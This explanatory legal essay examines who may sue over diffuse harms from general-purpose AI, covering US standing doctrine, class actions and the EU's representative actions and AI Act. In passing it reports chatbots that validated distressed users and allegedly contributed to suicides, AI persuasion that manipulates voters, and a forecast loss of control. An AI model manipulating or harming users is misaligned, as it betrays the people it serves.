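# Who Can Bring Legal Challenges Against Diffuse Harms from General-Purpose AI

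## What diffuse AI harm is and why nobody may be able to sue over it

Standing, or *locus standi*, is the rule that decides whether a person may have a court hear a particular claim. If a court finds no standing, it dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant did anything wrong. People usually qualify by showing that they suffered a loss themselves, so a pedestrian hit by a car may sue the driver, but a bystander who merely disapproves of the driving may not. The rule causes more trouble when harm falls on a whole population, as air pollution does, than when it falls on particular people. Researchers expect some of the harms from general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) to be spread across a population in this way.

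*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of serving one specialised function. Examples include image generators, the models behind chatbots, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act, set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, adds that other companies can build such a model into many different products. This matters in court because the company that develops a model is often not the one that deploys it in a product or service. A bank's customer-service assistant, for example, may run on a model that the bank did not train and cannot inspect.

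Diffuse harm is harm spread across many people or shared interests, so that no one person has a large or provable share of it. Each person may lose too little to justify a lawsuit, or a few people may lose a great deal without anyone being able to tell who they are. The harm may also be to something that belongs to no one in particular, such as the fairness of an election.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

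*Beyond the individual* (2021), by Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, is mainly about damage to things that everyone shares. Smuha follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and she distinguishes types of harm by whose interest is set back. If police officers wrongly stop a man because their facial recognition system works badly on darker skin, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of the individual harms to all the people of colour whom the system exposes to the same treatment, even if they are strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which everyone holds, including people whom no camera ever scanned.

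Her second example shows the difference between the levels more clearly. A campaign uses AI to profile voters from their personal data and send each of them messages designed to manipulate them. Those voters may have rights under data protection law, though they may have waived some of them by clicking "agree". Someone who never opened the app has no such claim but still lives under the government that the election produces.

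If a court requires a special, personal loss for standing, it will not find one when an election is made unfair, because every voter has the same interest in a fair election. This is true whether that interest belongs to society as a whole or, as a sceptic could argue, society is just individuals and "societal" harm is only individual harm very widely shared.

Smuha gives two reasons why law built around individual victims misses this kind of harm. The first is that individuals will often fail to bring even the claims they do have, so society cannot rely on their lawsuits for protection. People may not know that an AI system affected them, or may be unable to prove it, because the system's workings and its use are hidden (the knowledge gap problem). They may know but decide that the loss is too small to justify the cost of going to court (the threshold problem). Or they may have consented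 in exchange for a service, without knowing or caring how the practice affects everyone else (the egocentrism problem). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) supports the point about the knowledge gap. It finds that many AI systems used for decisions about people are too opaque, and that this impedes access to justice.

The second part concerns societal harm itself, which tends to appear long after the conduct that caused it. It usually comes from repeated acts that each look harmless alone. Many hands contribute to it, including the makers of a system's components, the staff of the organisation that uses the system, and other organisations doing the same thing. Smuha was writing before ChatGPT, mostly about systems built for one task, where a claimant can at least identify the organisation that chose to use the system for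 that task. When one general-purpose model underlies thousands of products, the chain of contributors is longer and the many-hands problem is worse.

Like these AI harms, pollution builds up over time and leaves each person with a small or uncertain share of the harm. European legislators responded with environmental rules that do not depend on individual victims. Smuha proposes borrowing several of these rules for AI, including a right to go to court without showing individual harm. She concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because inspectors can measure an oil spill but have no equally good way to measure damage to the rule of law. She also acknowledges that individual rights can sometimes address diffuse harm, as in the Dutch *Urgenda* climate case of 2019, but courts in such cases typically still require some showing of individual harm.

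### Which harms are documented and which are forecast

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, offer the fullest list of what might be at stake. They started from 1,781 documents, kept 86, and sorted the large-scale risks they found there into 13 categories with 50 contributing causes. "Systemic risk" here follows the AI Act: roughly, a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. (In finance the same phrase means the collapse of an entire system through linked failures.)

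The categories differ a good deal in how diffuse they are. "Information", which covers large-scale influence on how people learn and communicate, is diffuse almost by definition. So is "democracy", the erosion of democratic processes and of trust in institutions, and so are most of the effects under "economy", "environment" and "power". "Warfare" and "security" are less diffuse, since a cyberattack on a hospital, for example, would have identifiable victims. "Harms to non-humans" has no human claimant. Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks usually build up gradually and seldom have a single source, which makes them more like climate change than like an accident. Several of their 50 causes, such as the difficulty of recognising harm and of assigning responsibility when many actors are involved, are also reasons a lawsuit would fail. This is not independent support for Smuha, because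 Uuk and colleagues used Smuha's article, among others, to design their search.

The taxonomy lists the risks that academics write about. By design, it includes no judgment about whether any of them is plausible, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and it is uneven.

The best-documented harms are mostly the least diffuse. The United Nations panel reports an estimate that people have made sexualised deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) from the images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. It also describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to suicides by validating whatever distressed users told them. Very many people may suffer such harms, but each has their own injury to bring to court.

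Erosion of trust in information is harder to measure. Researchers found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. The United Nations panel describes a further effect, the "liar's dividend": once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily deny it. The count shows that such fakes exist, but not how far public trust has fallen or how much of any fall is due to AI. The panel is also not quite consistent about elections. It states in one passage that deepfakes have heavily influenced some of them, but notes in another that experts disagree about the role of AI in the best-known cases. One of these is the presidential election that Romania's Constitutional Court annulled. Part of that dispute is about which videos a social media platform recommended, which concerns a ranking algorithm and does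 not obviously involve general-purpose AI.

Researchers have documented that AI can manipulate people at scale, but mass harm from it is still largely a forecast. According to the United Nations panel, a model tuned for persuasion moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points in laboratory experiments, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. Bengio and colleagues, who drew on evidence published before December 2025, found real cases of AI-assisted manipulation but judged it not yet widespread.

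Evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. The United Nations panel likewise cites both a relative decline in employment among exposed American workers aged 22 to 25 and Danish studies that found almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. Loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is a predicted harm. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas.

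### An invented example: 500 injuries and no winning claim

Harm can also be serious, physical and certain across all users, yet leave every victim without a winning case. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 50 million users. Without it, 10 in every 100,000 of them would suffer a particular injury in a given year, or 5,000 cases. With it, the rate is 11 in 100,000, or 5,500 cases. The chatbot therefore causes 500 extra injuries a year.

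If one of the 5,500 sues in an American civil court, the claimant must show that the defendant's conduct "more likely than not" caused the injury, which means a probability above 50 percent. Courts in some continental European countries, including Spain, require a higher probability. If nothing distinguishes this claimant from the others, the chance that the chatbot caused the injury is 500 divided by 5,500, or about 9 percent. The claim therefore fails, and the same claim by any of the other 5,499 would fail too. The table shows how far the rate would have to rise to change the result.

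| Injuries per 100,000 users a year | Total cases | Extra cases | Chance that the chatbot caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no effect) | 5,000 | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 5,500 | 500 | 9% |
| 15 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 33% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 21 | 10,500 | 5,500 | 52% |

The injury rate has to more than double from its baseline of 10 per 100,000 before the chatbot's developer can owe compensation. If the rate rises to 20, the chatbot injures 5,000 people a year and the developer owes them nothing. If it rises to 21, the developer may owe full compensation to all 10,500 people injured that year, including 5,000 whom the chatbot did not hurt.

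Lawyers call this the problem of the indeterminate plaintiff, and courts faced it long before chatbots existed. The American judge Jack Weinstein (1984), in *In re Agent Orange Product Liability Litigation*, dealt with it in claims by veterans exposed to a herbicide in the Vietnam War. He imagined a product that raises the number of cancers in a population from 1,000 to 1,100, so that about 9 percent of the cancers are due to the product, and concluded that under traditional principles no plaintiff could recover. The difficulty is that studies of large groups can show that something can cause a disease, but mostly cannot show that it caused a particular person's disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), written for judges, calls the first general causation and the second specific causation.

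Weinstein thought that a class action, one case on behalf of everyone affected, might solve this problem. The court would work out the total harm the defendant caused and divide the money among all the injured in proportion to the odds that the defendant caused each injury. In the chatbot example, if each injury caused a loss of $1 million, the company would pay $500 million and each of the 5,500 injured people would receive about $91,000. The 500 whom the chatbot injured would get far too little, and the other 5,000 would get money for injuries it did not cause, but the company would pay for roughly the harm it did. He was warier of requiring the defendant to disprove causation in each case, since a company that could not would pay for all 5,500 injuries.

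The example simplifies in two ways. It assumes that somebody knows what the injury rate would have been without the chatbot. In practice, people already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The example also assumes that nothing distinguishes one case from another, but a chatbot conversation, unlike exposure to a herbicide, can leave a transcript. In a case that the United Nations panel recounts from testimony to the US Congress, the record includes a chatbot's last messages to a 14-year-old boy before his death. Such evidence could make one family's case much stronger than the average, but it can't help where the harm leaves no record.

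### Four questions that a lawsuit has to answer

Each of the 5,500 claimants has a real injury, and many courts would let them sue, but they lose later because they lack proof. Discussions of AI and the courts often conflate obstacles such as standing and proof, and it helps to separate four questions.

Standing determines who may sue. In the chatbot example, the possible claimants include an injured user, a consumer organisation, a public official and a citizen who has never used the product.

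A claimant might sue the developer that trained the model, a different company that deployed it, or a regulator that failed to act against either. These defendants can owe different duties. Some claims, particularly those based on constitutional rights, may be available only against public authorities.

A claimant must allege a legal wrong, because not every harm involves a breach of the law. The claimant may argue that the developer was careless, that the product was defective, that the advertising misled consumers or that the state neglected a duty. If no rule forbids what the defendant did, the claim fails however many people suffered and whoever brings it. Causation is usually part of proving the wrong, though some courts also consider it when they decide on standing.

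Damages can compensate a user for medical bills, but they are of little use for a general loss of trust in news. A claimant in that situation would more likely want a court order that stops a practice, requires the publication of information or makes a regulator do its job.

Even a broad answer to the first question would not settle the other three. A consumer organisation allowed to sue over the chatbot would still need a defendant, a breach of the law and a remedy. However, it could ask for a change to the product, and so might not have to prove which 500 people the product injured.

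Legal systems follow three broad kinds of rule on who may sue. Some courts, most prominently the federal courts of the United States, require claimants to show an injury of their own. Other rules, such as the European Union's for consumer claims, let designated bodies or officials sue on behalf of the people affected. The most open rules let any public-spirited person ask a court to act for others or for the public at large, and Indian public interest litigation (PIL) is the leading example.

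## Courts that require a personal injury: the United States

Article III of the United States Constitution allows federal courts to decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court reads those words as requiring the plaintiff to have a personal stake in the outcome. The late Justice Antonin Scalia summarized this requirement as the question "What's it to you?" Because the rule comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot waive it. It applies to every federal lawsuit over AI, whether against a company or a government agency.

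### Injury, causation and redress

The standard statement of the test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must consult the government's wildlife officials before they fund anything that could threaten a protected species. In 1986 the government adopted a rule that this duty did not cover projects abroad, and Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, set out three things a claimant has to show.

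The first requirement is an injury in fact. The injury must be concrete (real) and particularised (affecting the claimant personally), and it must have already happened or be imminent. Defenders of Wildlife relied on two of its members. One had travelled to Egypt and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile. She believed that American-backed work on the Aswan High Dam would harm the crocodiles. The other had visited a part of Sri Lanka where an American-funded development threatened elephants and leopards. Asked when she would return, she said she did not know, because there was a civil war. The Court accepted that the law can protect an interest in seeing an animal, but held that "some day" intentions did not make the injury imminent. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed, though he admitted that requiring the women to buy airline tickets might seem trivial.

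The second requirement is causation, which means the injury must be traceable to the defendant and not to someone else's independent choice. The third is redressability, which means a ruling for the claimant must be likely to help. Four justices thought the group failed this requirement too. The American agency supplied less than 10 percent of the money for the Sri Lankan project, and the group had not shown that the project would stop or do less damage without that money.

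How much a claimant must show depends on the stage of the case. General allegations can be enough at the start, but by trial the claimant needs evidence, which the injured users in the earlier chatbot example would lack. The test is also harder to meet when the complaint is that the government failed to regulate someone else, such as an agency being too lenient with an AI developer, because the claimant has to show how the other party would have responded to regulation.

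### Why a grievance that everyone shares fails

The Endangered Species Act allows "any person" to sue over a violation, and a lower court had read this as giving everyone a right to have the consultation take place. The Supreme Court disagreed, because federal courts do not hear "generalised grievances", in which the claimant's only complaint is that the government is breaking the law. In 1974, for example, the Court held that a taxpayer could not sue to have the Central Intelligence Agency's spending published, as the Constitution arguably requires, because the secrecy affected him no differently from anyone else.

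Many people can have standing over the same harm if each suffers a concrete injury. Scalia set mass frauds and mass accidents apart for this reason. If a chatbot physically injured a million users, all of them could have standing, but a voter whose only complaint was an unfair election would not.

*Lujan* does allow some suits to enforce procedural rights. Someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam may sue because the government skipped an environmental impact statement, without proving that the statement would have changed the decision, but someone who lives at the other end of the country may not. Congress could presumably require impact assessments for AI systems and let people enforce that requirement on the same terms, but each claimant would still need a concrete interest that the system threatened.

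Kennedy also wrote that Congress may define new injuries and new chains of causation, so that a case exists where none did before. Twenty-nine years later, the justices disagreed about how far Congress can go.

### A legal violation without a concrete injury

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, carried an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. The salesman refused to sell to him, and his wife bought the car instead.

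Ramirez sued under a federal law that requires credit agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. The law lets consumers claim between $100 and $1,000 for a wilful breach without proving a loss. He represented a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded each of them more than $7,000, or over $60 million in all, and an appeal court cut the total to about $40 million.

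In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that most of the class lacked standing to sue in federal court. During the period covered by the case, TransUnion had sent the reports of only 1,853 members, including Ramirez, to outside businesses. Those members had standing because their injury closely resembled defamation, for which American courts have long allowed people to sue. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to anyone. The Court compared this to writing an insulting letter and leaving it in a drawer. Only Ramirez had standing on two further claims, which concerned the format of letters TransUnion had sent to consumers.

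The 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion might have sent out their files at any time. The Court answered that a substantial and imminent risk of future harm can support a request for an order to prevent that harm, but cannot by itself support a claim for damages. It left open whether exposure to a risk might cause a separate injury.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh illustrated the majority's view with a hypothetical factory in Maine that breaks a federal environmental law and pollutes a neighbour's land. The neighbour could sue. The majority reasoned that "an injury in law is not an injury in fact", so a resident of Hawaii who objected to the same pollution could not sue, even if Congress passed a law allowing it and offering a cash award.

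Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, argued that TransUnion owed its duties to each consumer individually and had injured each of them by breaching those duties. His argument has some force because, unlike the resident of Hawaii, the 6,332 consumers were the subjects of the false alerts. The point matters for AI because companies can hold large numbers of automated inferences about people, and many may be wrong without ever being disclosed to anyone outside the company.

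### Limits on campaign groups

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) makes it difficult for organisations that care about an issue to sue in place of individuals who have too little at stake. Four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion challenged Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to obtain. None of them prescribed or used the drug, and all nine justices agreed that they lacked standing.

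The doctors argued that complications from the drug might force them to take part in abortions against their conscience, but federal law already protected them from that. They also argued that treating such patients would take up their time and raise their insurance costs. The Court found the link between the relaxed rules and these harms too speculative. It added that doctors have never been able to challenge a relaxed safety rule just because it might bring them more patients.

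The associations argued that the FDA's decisions had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education, which left less for their other work. Several organisations had won standing with similar arguments since *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Court let a fair-housing group sue a landlord whose false information had interfered with its counselling service. The Court now called *Havens* an unusual case and held that a group "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to investigate and oppose what it dislikes. The associations' supporters also suggested that if the associations could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court replied that this has never been a reason to find standing, and that some questions are left to the political process.

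Organisations can still sue over a direct injury to their own activities, or on behalf of a member who could have sued alone, as Defenders of Wildlife tried to do. An AI safety group would therefore do better to look for an injured member than to rely on its expertise or research budget.

### The case for the rule

The main argument for the rule is that no government can pursue every breach of every statute, and the choice of which to pursue belongs to the executive branch, under a president whom voters can remove. Private claimants and their lawyers choose cases for their own reasons, which may include money, and they answer to no electorate. If anyone could sue over any violation, these claimants, their lawyers and the judges would decide how strictly to apply the law to every company and agency. Scalia argued in *Lujan* that Congress may not allow such suits, because the Constitution gives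 the president the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

A second argument is that courts make better decisions when someone has really been injured. An injured person can tell the court what a product did, when, and what harm resulted, and the judges can see what their ruling would change. Without such facts, they would be deciding questions in the abstract. The argument has some force for AI, where a broad ruling about "chatbots" could be wrong about most of them within a year.

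The rule also protects the people most directly affected, who may not want a lawsuit or may want a different one. If a stranger brings a weak case and loses, the victims have to live with the precedent. The rule gives legislatures time to act first as well. A harm that falls on everyone gives every voter a reason to vote on it, so elections may seem a better way to deal with it than lawsuits.

Some of these arguments are stronger than others. An airline ticket would have given one member of Defenders of Wildlife standing, but it would hardly have improved the group's legal arguments. Voting is a poor remedy when people do not know about a harm, or when the harm is to the election itself. The separation of powers can also be a reason to hear a suit, because when Congress has passed a law that allows it, judges who refuse to hear it are overruling an elected branch. Justice Elena Kagan made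 this complaint in her own dissent in *TransUnion*, accusing the majority of using a doctrine of judicial modesty to enlarge judges' power.

### How AI claims fare under the test

The table applies these decisions to some possible claimants. The results are predictions, since courts have not ruled on most of these situations.

| Claimant | Likely result in federal court | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A job applicant whom an AI screening tool rejected | Standing | The applicant lost a chance of a job |
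| A person about whom an AI system stores a false statement that nobody else has seen | No standing for damages | The position of the 6,332 in *TransUnion* |
| A voter who thinks deepfakes swung an election | No standing | Every voter has the same complaint |
| A resident who wants a regulator to restrain an AI developer | Doubtful | The result depends on how the developer would respond |
| A group that has spent its budget on studying chatbots | No standing | The group chose to spend the money |
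| A person who fears a future loss of control over AI | No standing | The injury is not imminent |

Judges can disagree about where a claim falls, as two suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show. In *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI*, two online news publishers alleged that the company had violated a federal copyright statute by removing authors' names and copyright notices from their articles before using them to train its models. In November 2024 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, dismissed the case for lack of standing. The publishers had not shown that ChatGPT had reproduced any of their articles without credit, and she thought it was unlikely to do so. Relying on *TransUnion*, she held that removing the information was not in itself a concrete injury.

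The Intercept, another news site, brought a very similar claim in the same court. Judge Jed Rakoff let it go ahead against OpenAI, and in February 2025 he explained that the injury was close enough to copyright infringement, which courts have recognised as a wrong for centuries. The two judges considered much the same conduct but reached different results, largely because they compared it with different older wrongs. A claimant with a new kind of harm may therefore need to find an older wrong that resembles it closely enough, and there is no obvious one for harms such as the erosion of public trust.

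*A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss et al., 2022) explains more generally why harms from algorithms fit the test badly. Machine learning systems draw patterns from data about whole populations and apply them to individuals. The source of a harm is therefore often collective, but courts recognise the harm only when it reaches a particular person. The paper's example is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. Williams could sue because he was arrested, but someone who merely belonged to a group that the system misidentified more often could not have sued over the system's biased training data.

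Metcalf and colleagues add that much of the damage is uncertain and delayed. After a data breach, for example, a thief may wait years before combining and using the stolen records, and courts have often refused to treat the victims' anxiety in the meantime as an injury. Claimants also face the knowledge gap that Smuha describes, because developers hold the documents that would show how a system worked. Developers have a reason not to investigate whether their products cause harm, since a company that knows of a danger and ignores it is easier to sue.

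The account is persuasive about evidence, but it sometimes uses "standing" too loosely. Two of its main examples are suits by Black and LGBTQ+ video makers who claimed that YouTube's moderation software discriminated against them. According to the paper, the courts dismissed these suits for reasons other than standing, including a lack of evidence that YouTube meant to discriminate and the rule that the constitutional guarantee of free speech does not bind private companies. A more generous standing rule would not have changed either outcome. Individual suits can also achieve more than the theory suggests. When Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a facial recognition match, which protects residents who could not have sued.

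### Who brings AI cases in practice

Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, examined which AI disputes federal judges write about. In April 2026, they searched the government's online collection of court opinions for those that mentioned AI in their first ten pages, and found 727. One researcher read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 from 2006 to 2026. The team developed its categories by reading batches of ten opinions, used the AI model GPT-5 to classify the rest, and checked a random sample of 50 by hand.

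In 217 of the 559 opinions, AI was only a tool in the litigation, typically because someone had filed a document written by a chatbot. The other 342 were about the effects of AI outside the courtroom.

| Party | Opinions in which it sued | Opinions in which someone sued it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 138 | 265 |
| Individuals, including class actions | 150 | 43 |
| Investors and shareholders | 23 | 2 |
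| Government bodies | 21 | 24 |
| All others, including non-profits | 10 | 8 |

The largest group, 135 opinions, concerned intellectual property, and in 57 of these one owner of an AI system sued another. Consumer protection accounted for 86, data protection for 43, physical and other harmful conduct for 38, discrimination for 22 and unfair competition for 18.

Campaigning organisations rarely appear as claimants. Schools, honour societies, religious bodies and non-profits together are the claimants in no more than 10 opinions. One exception is a suit by the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire over telephone calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. The calls attacked an election, a diffuse harm, but the suit relied on a law about nuisance telephone calls, which reach particular people.

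Yu and Hutson then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, as it stood in March 2026. The database had 84 incidents of disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale, and 261 under failures and limitations of AI systems. Neither category had a clear counterpart among the opinions. The database also had 147 incidents of discrimination or unequal performance, compared with 22 opinions. Opinions on intellectual property, however, outnumbered the incidents in the nearest database category, which had two.

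This is good evidence that the cases federal judges see are a poor guide to the harm AI does, but it is weaker evidence about standing. Counts of incidents and opinions are not directly comparable, because one lawsuit can produce several opinions and many harms produce no lawsuit. Yu and Hutson list standing as one of several barriers, along with arbitration clauses, online platforms' legal immunity for what their users post, and the need to prove intent in some discrimination cases. They did not count how many claims each barrier stopped. Their search also missed opinions that used words such as "algorithm" instead of "AI", disputes that ended without a written opinion, and all state court cases.

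### What class actions add

Of the opinions in cases brought by individuals, 37 involved class actions. Most relied on consumer protection statutes. A class action helps plaintiffs by spreading the cost of suing. A customer who wasted $50 because a chatbot misled them will not pay an expert to examine the model, but a million such customers can split the fee.

AI can make class actions easier to bring, because members of a class must have an important question in common, and an algorithm used on all of them can provide one. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together for sex discrimination, mainly because local managers had decided pay and promotions, each for their own reasons. If one algorithm had made all those decisions, the women could have tested it for bias and used the result for everyone.

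Other uses of AI make claims harder to combine. A chatbot has a different conversation with every customer and may answer the same question differently on different days. If customers claim it deceived them, the court may have to read each conversation. Claims about how a developer trained a model are therefore easier to combine than claims about what the model later told its users.

However, under *TransUnion*, every member of a class action must have standing in order to receive damages. This limits what legislatures can achieve. They could ban a particular use of AI and promise a fixed sum to everyone subjected to it, whatever the outcome, which would make the members' claims almost identical. But in federal court, members who could not show a concrete harm still could not recover damages. A job applicant in Massachusetts brought a claim of roughly this kind against CVS, a pharmacy chain,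 alleging that software which assessed candidates' honesty in video interviews broke the state's ban on lie detector tests for job applicants.

People also usually cannot combine claims that fail individually into one that succeeds. A developer could probably remove any single obscure novel from its training data without making its model worse, so the novelist would struggle to show that the company had profited from that book. Removing every obscure novel might make the model much worse. The novelists as a group contributed something valuable, but courts generally treat a class as a collection of individual claims, and each may be worth nothing. Many companies' terms of service also send disputes to private arbitration and forbid class actions, and courts generally enforce these terms.

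### State courts

Article III binds only the federal courts. Each state sets its own standing rule, and some are much looser, so a claim dismissed for lack of standing in federal court may go forward in state court. State courts can even hear many claims under federal law. In his dissent in *TransUnion*, Justice Thomas pointed out that the company's victory might therefore be worth little, since consumers with no concrete injury could take the same claims to a state court.

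Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or facial geometry without consent. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that plaintiffs need not show any further harm. The statute has become one of the main tools for challenging facial recognition.

State courts fill only part of the gap. Some states apply tests close to the federal one, and a generous standing rule does not help if state law does not forbid the conduct. Congress has also reserved some subjects, including copyright, to the federal courts, so the publishers in *Raw Story* could not simply have refiled their claim in a state court. A law like the one in Illinois still depends on individuals, each of whom must show that a company took their own data. For harms that nobody can claim as their own, a state has to rely on its attorney general or another body authorized by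 law to sue for the public.

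## Suits by approved organisations and public officials

A legislature can authorise someone to sue over a harm that is not specific to any one person. The European Union (EU) gives this authority mainly to consumer organisations, American states give it to their attorneys general, and Brazil gives it to prosecutors, public defenders and associations.

### The EU's Representative Actions Directive

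The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), usually called the Representative Actions Directive, requires every member state to let approved bodies, known as qualified entities, sue businesses on behalf of consumers. A qualified entity is typically a consumer organisation, though a member state may also choose a public body. National laws under the directive have applied since June 2023.

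An organisation that wants to sue in other EU member states must be a non-profit that has worked publicly to protect consumers for at least 12 months. It must publish its sources of funding and be independent of any business with a financial interest in the case. Its home government must check at least every five years that it still qualifies. Courts across the EU must accept its place on an official list as proof of standing, although they may still examine whether its purpose fits the case. For suits at home, each country sets its own criteria and may approve an organisation for a single case.

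A qualified entity can ask for an injunction ordering a business to stop an unlawful practice. The entity does not need consumers' permission, and it does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the business was careless. In the earlier example of a chatbot that injures 500 unidentifiable users, a consumer organisation could therefore seek an injunction without finding them. It would still have to show that the company had broken a law the directive covers.

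It can also ask for redress, such as compensation, repairs or refunds. Each country decides whether consumers must opt in to the case or are included unless they opt out, but people who live in another country must always opt in. The directive does not relax the rules on proving loss, so it would be no easier for the 500 to get compensation.

The loser of a redress case generally pays the winner's legal costs. Consumers normally pay at most a modest entry fee, so the organisation carries the financial risk. Member states must try to ensure that costs do not prevent organisations from suing, but they do not have to fund the cases. Where national law allows it, outside investors may fund a case, as long as they do not steer it against consumers' interests or finance a suit against a competitor. A court that finds a conflict of interest can make the organisation change its funding or, if necessary,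 reject its standing.

National laws can make these rights hard to use. Bulgaria's law took effect in February 2026 and waived court fees. In the March 2026 issue of *From collective harm to redress*, a newsletter from the European consumer federation BEUC, the Bulgarian National Association Active Consumers argues that fees were never the main problem. Organisations still have no reliable way to recover the cost of a case, and legislators rejected a proposal for a fund. A compensation claim also ends if fewer than ten consumers join in time. The association brings such cases itself, so it has an interest in easier rules, but its point about costs applies to any claim where each person lost only a few euros.

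Delay is another obstacle. The September issue of BEUC's newsletter reports that Dutch courts take an average of 554 days to decide whether a collective action may proceed. Spain, the only member state that has not yet put the directive into national law, has postponed the deadline for amendments to its bill 53 times.

### Bringing the AI Act within the directive

The directive covers only breaches of the EU laws listed in its first annex. The AI Act adds itself to that list, as the European Commission's *Article 110* page shows. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The Representative Actions Directive and the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* by the Irish law firm Matheson. Since then, a qualified entity has been able to sue over a breach of the AI Act just as it can over an unfair contract term.

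How useful this is depends on which of the Act's duties are in force. The EU postponed several of them in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original list of prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Most transparency duties, including those for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
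| New prohibitions, aimed at AI-made sexual images of children and of people who have not consented | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |

In late 2026, an organisation could not yet use the AI Act's high-risk rules to challenge a biased recruitment system, although discrimination law might still help. It could more easily challenge a company that failed to tell customers they were talking to a machine, because the disclosure requirement clearly protects consumers.

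The duties of model developers are harder to classify. According to the European Commission's page on its enforcement powers, companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale manipulation and damage to democratic processes. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models and order changes. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

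It is less clear whether a consumer organisation could sue a developer over the same duties. The directive covers a rule only to the extent that the rule protects consumers. An organisation could argue that a developer that ignores the risk of manipulation endangers everyone who uses its model. The developer could reply that the duty protects the public in general, and that the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce it. The directive has covered the Act for only four months, and this dispute has not yet arisen.

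Organisations have already sued over general-purpose AI under other laws. In May 2025 the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne for an urgent order to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused because it found, on a preliminary view, that Meta's plan broke neither data protection law nor the EU's Digital Markets Act.

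In February 2026 the Dutch foundation SOMI brought a collective action for damages against Meta in Germany. SOMI alleges that Meta unlawfully trained its AI on data from users and from people who never had an account. It also objects to what it calls the addictive design of Meta's chatbot. BEUC reports that SOMI is claiming up to €7,000 per person. MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026) lists the laws that SOMI says Meta broke, and the AI Act is not among them. BEUC's September round-up of cases against large technology companies also includes no suits under the Act.

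Organisations can also sue deployers. The North Rhine-Westphalian association sued the operator of a medical practice's website over false statements by its AI chatbot. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the association sought an injunction and that the case was still open to appeal in June 2026. Such a case can correct one company's website, but other businesses may use the same underlying model.

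### Complaints and data protection claims

Two other EU rules let people act in situations that the directive does not cover. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI systems. The complainant need not be a consumer or have suffered harm. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the complainant no right to a decision and no right to sue an authority that does nothing. Any such right would have to come from other law.

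Article 80 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people authorise a non-profit to act for them over a company's or public body's use of their data. They need not be consumers, so an employee can authorise a non-profit to act against an employer. Member states may also let non-profits act without anyone's authorisation. In a 2022 case against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that national law could allow a consumer association to do this, even without identifying an individual whose rights Meta had infringed.

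| Route | Who may act | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
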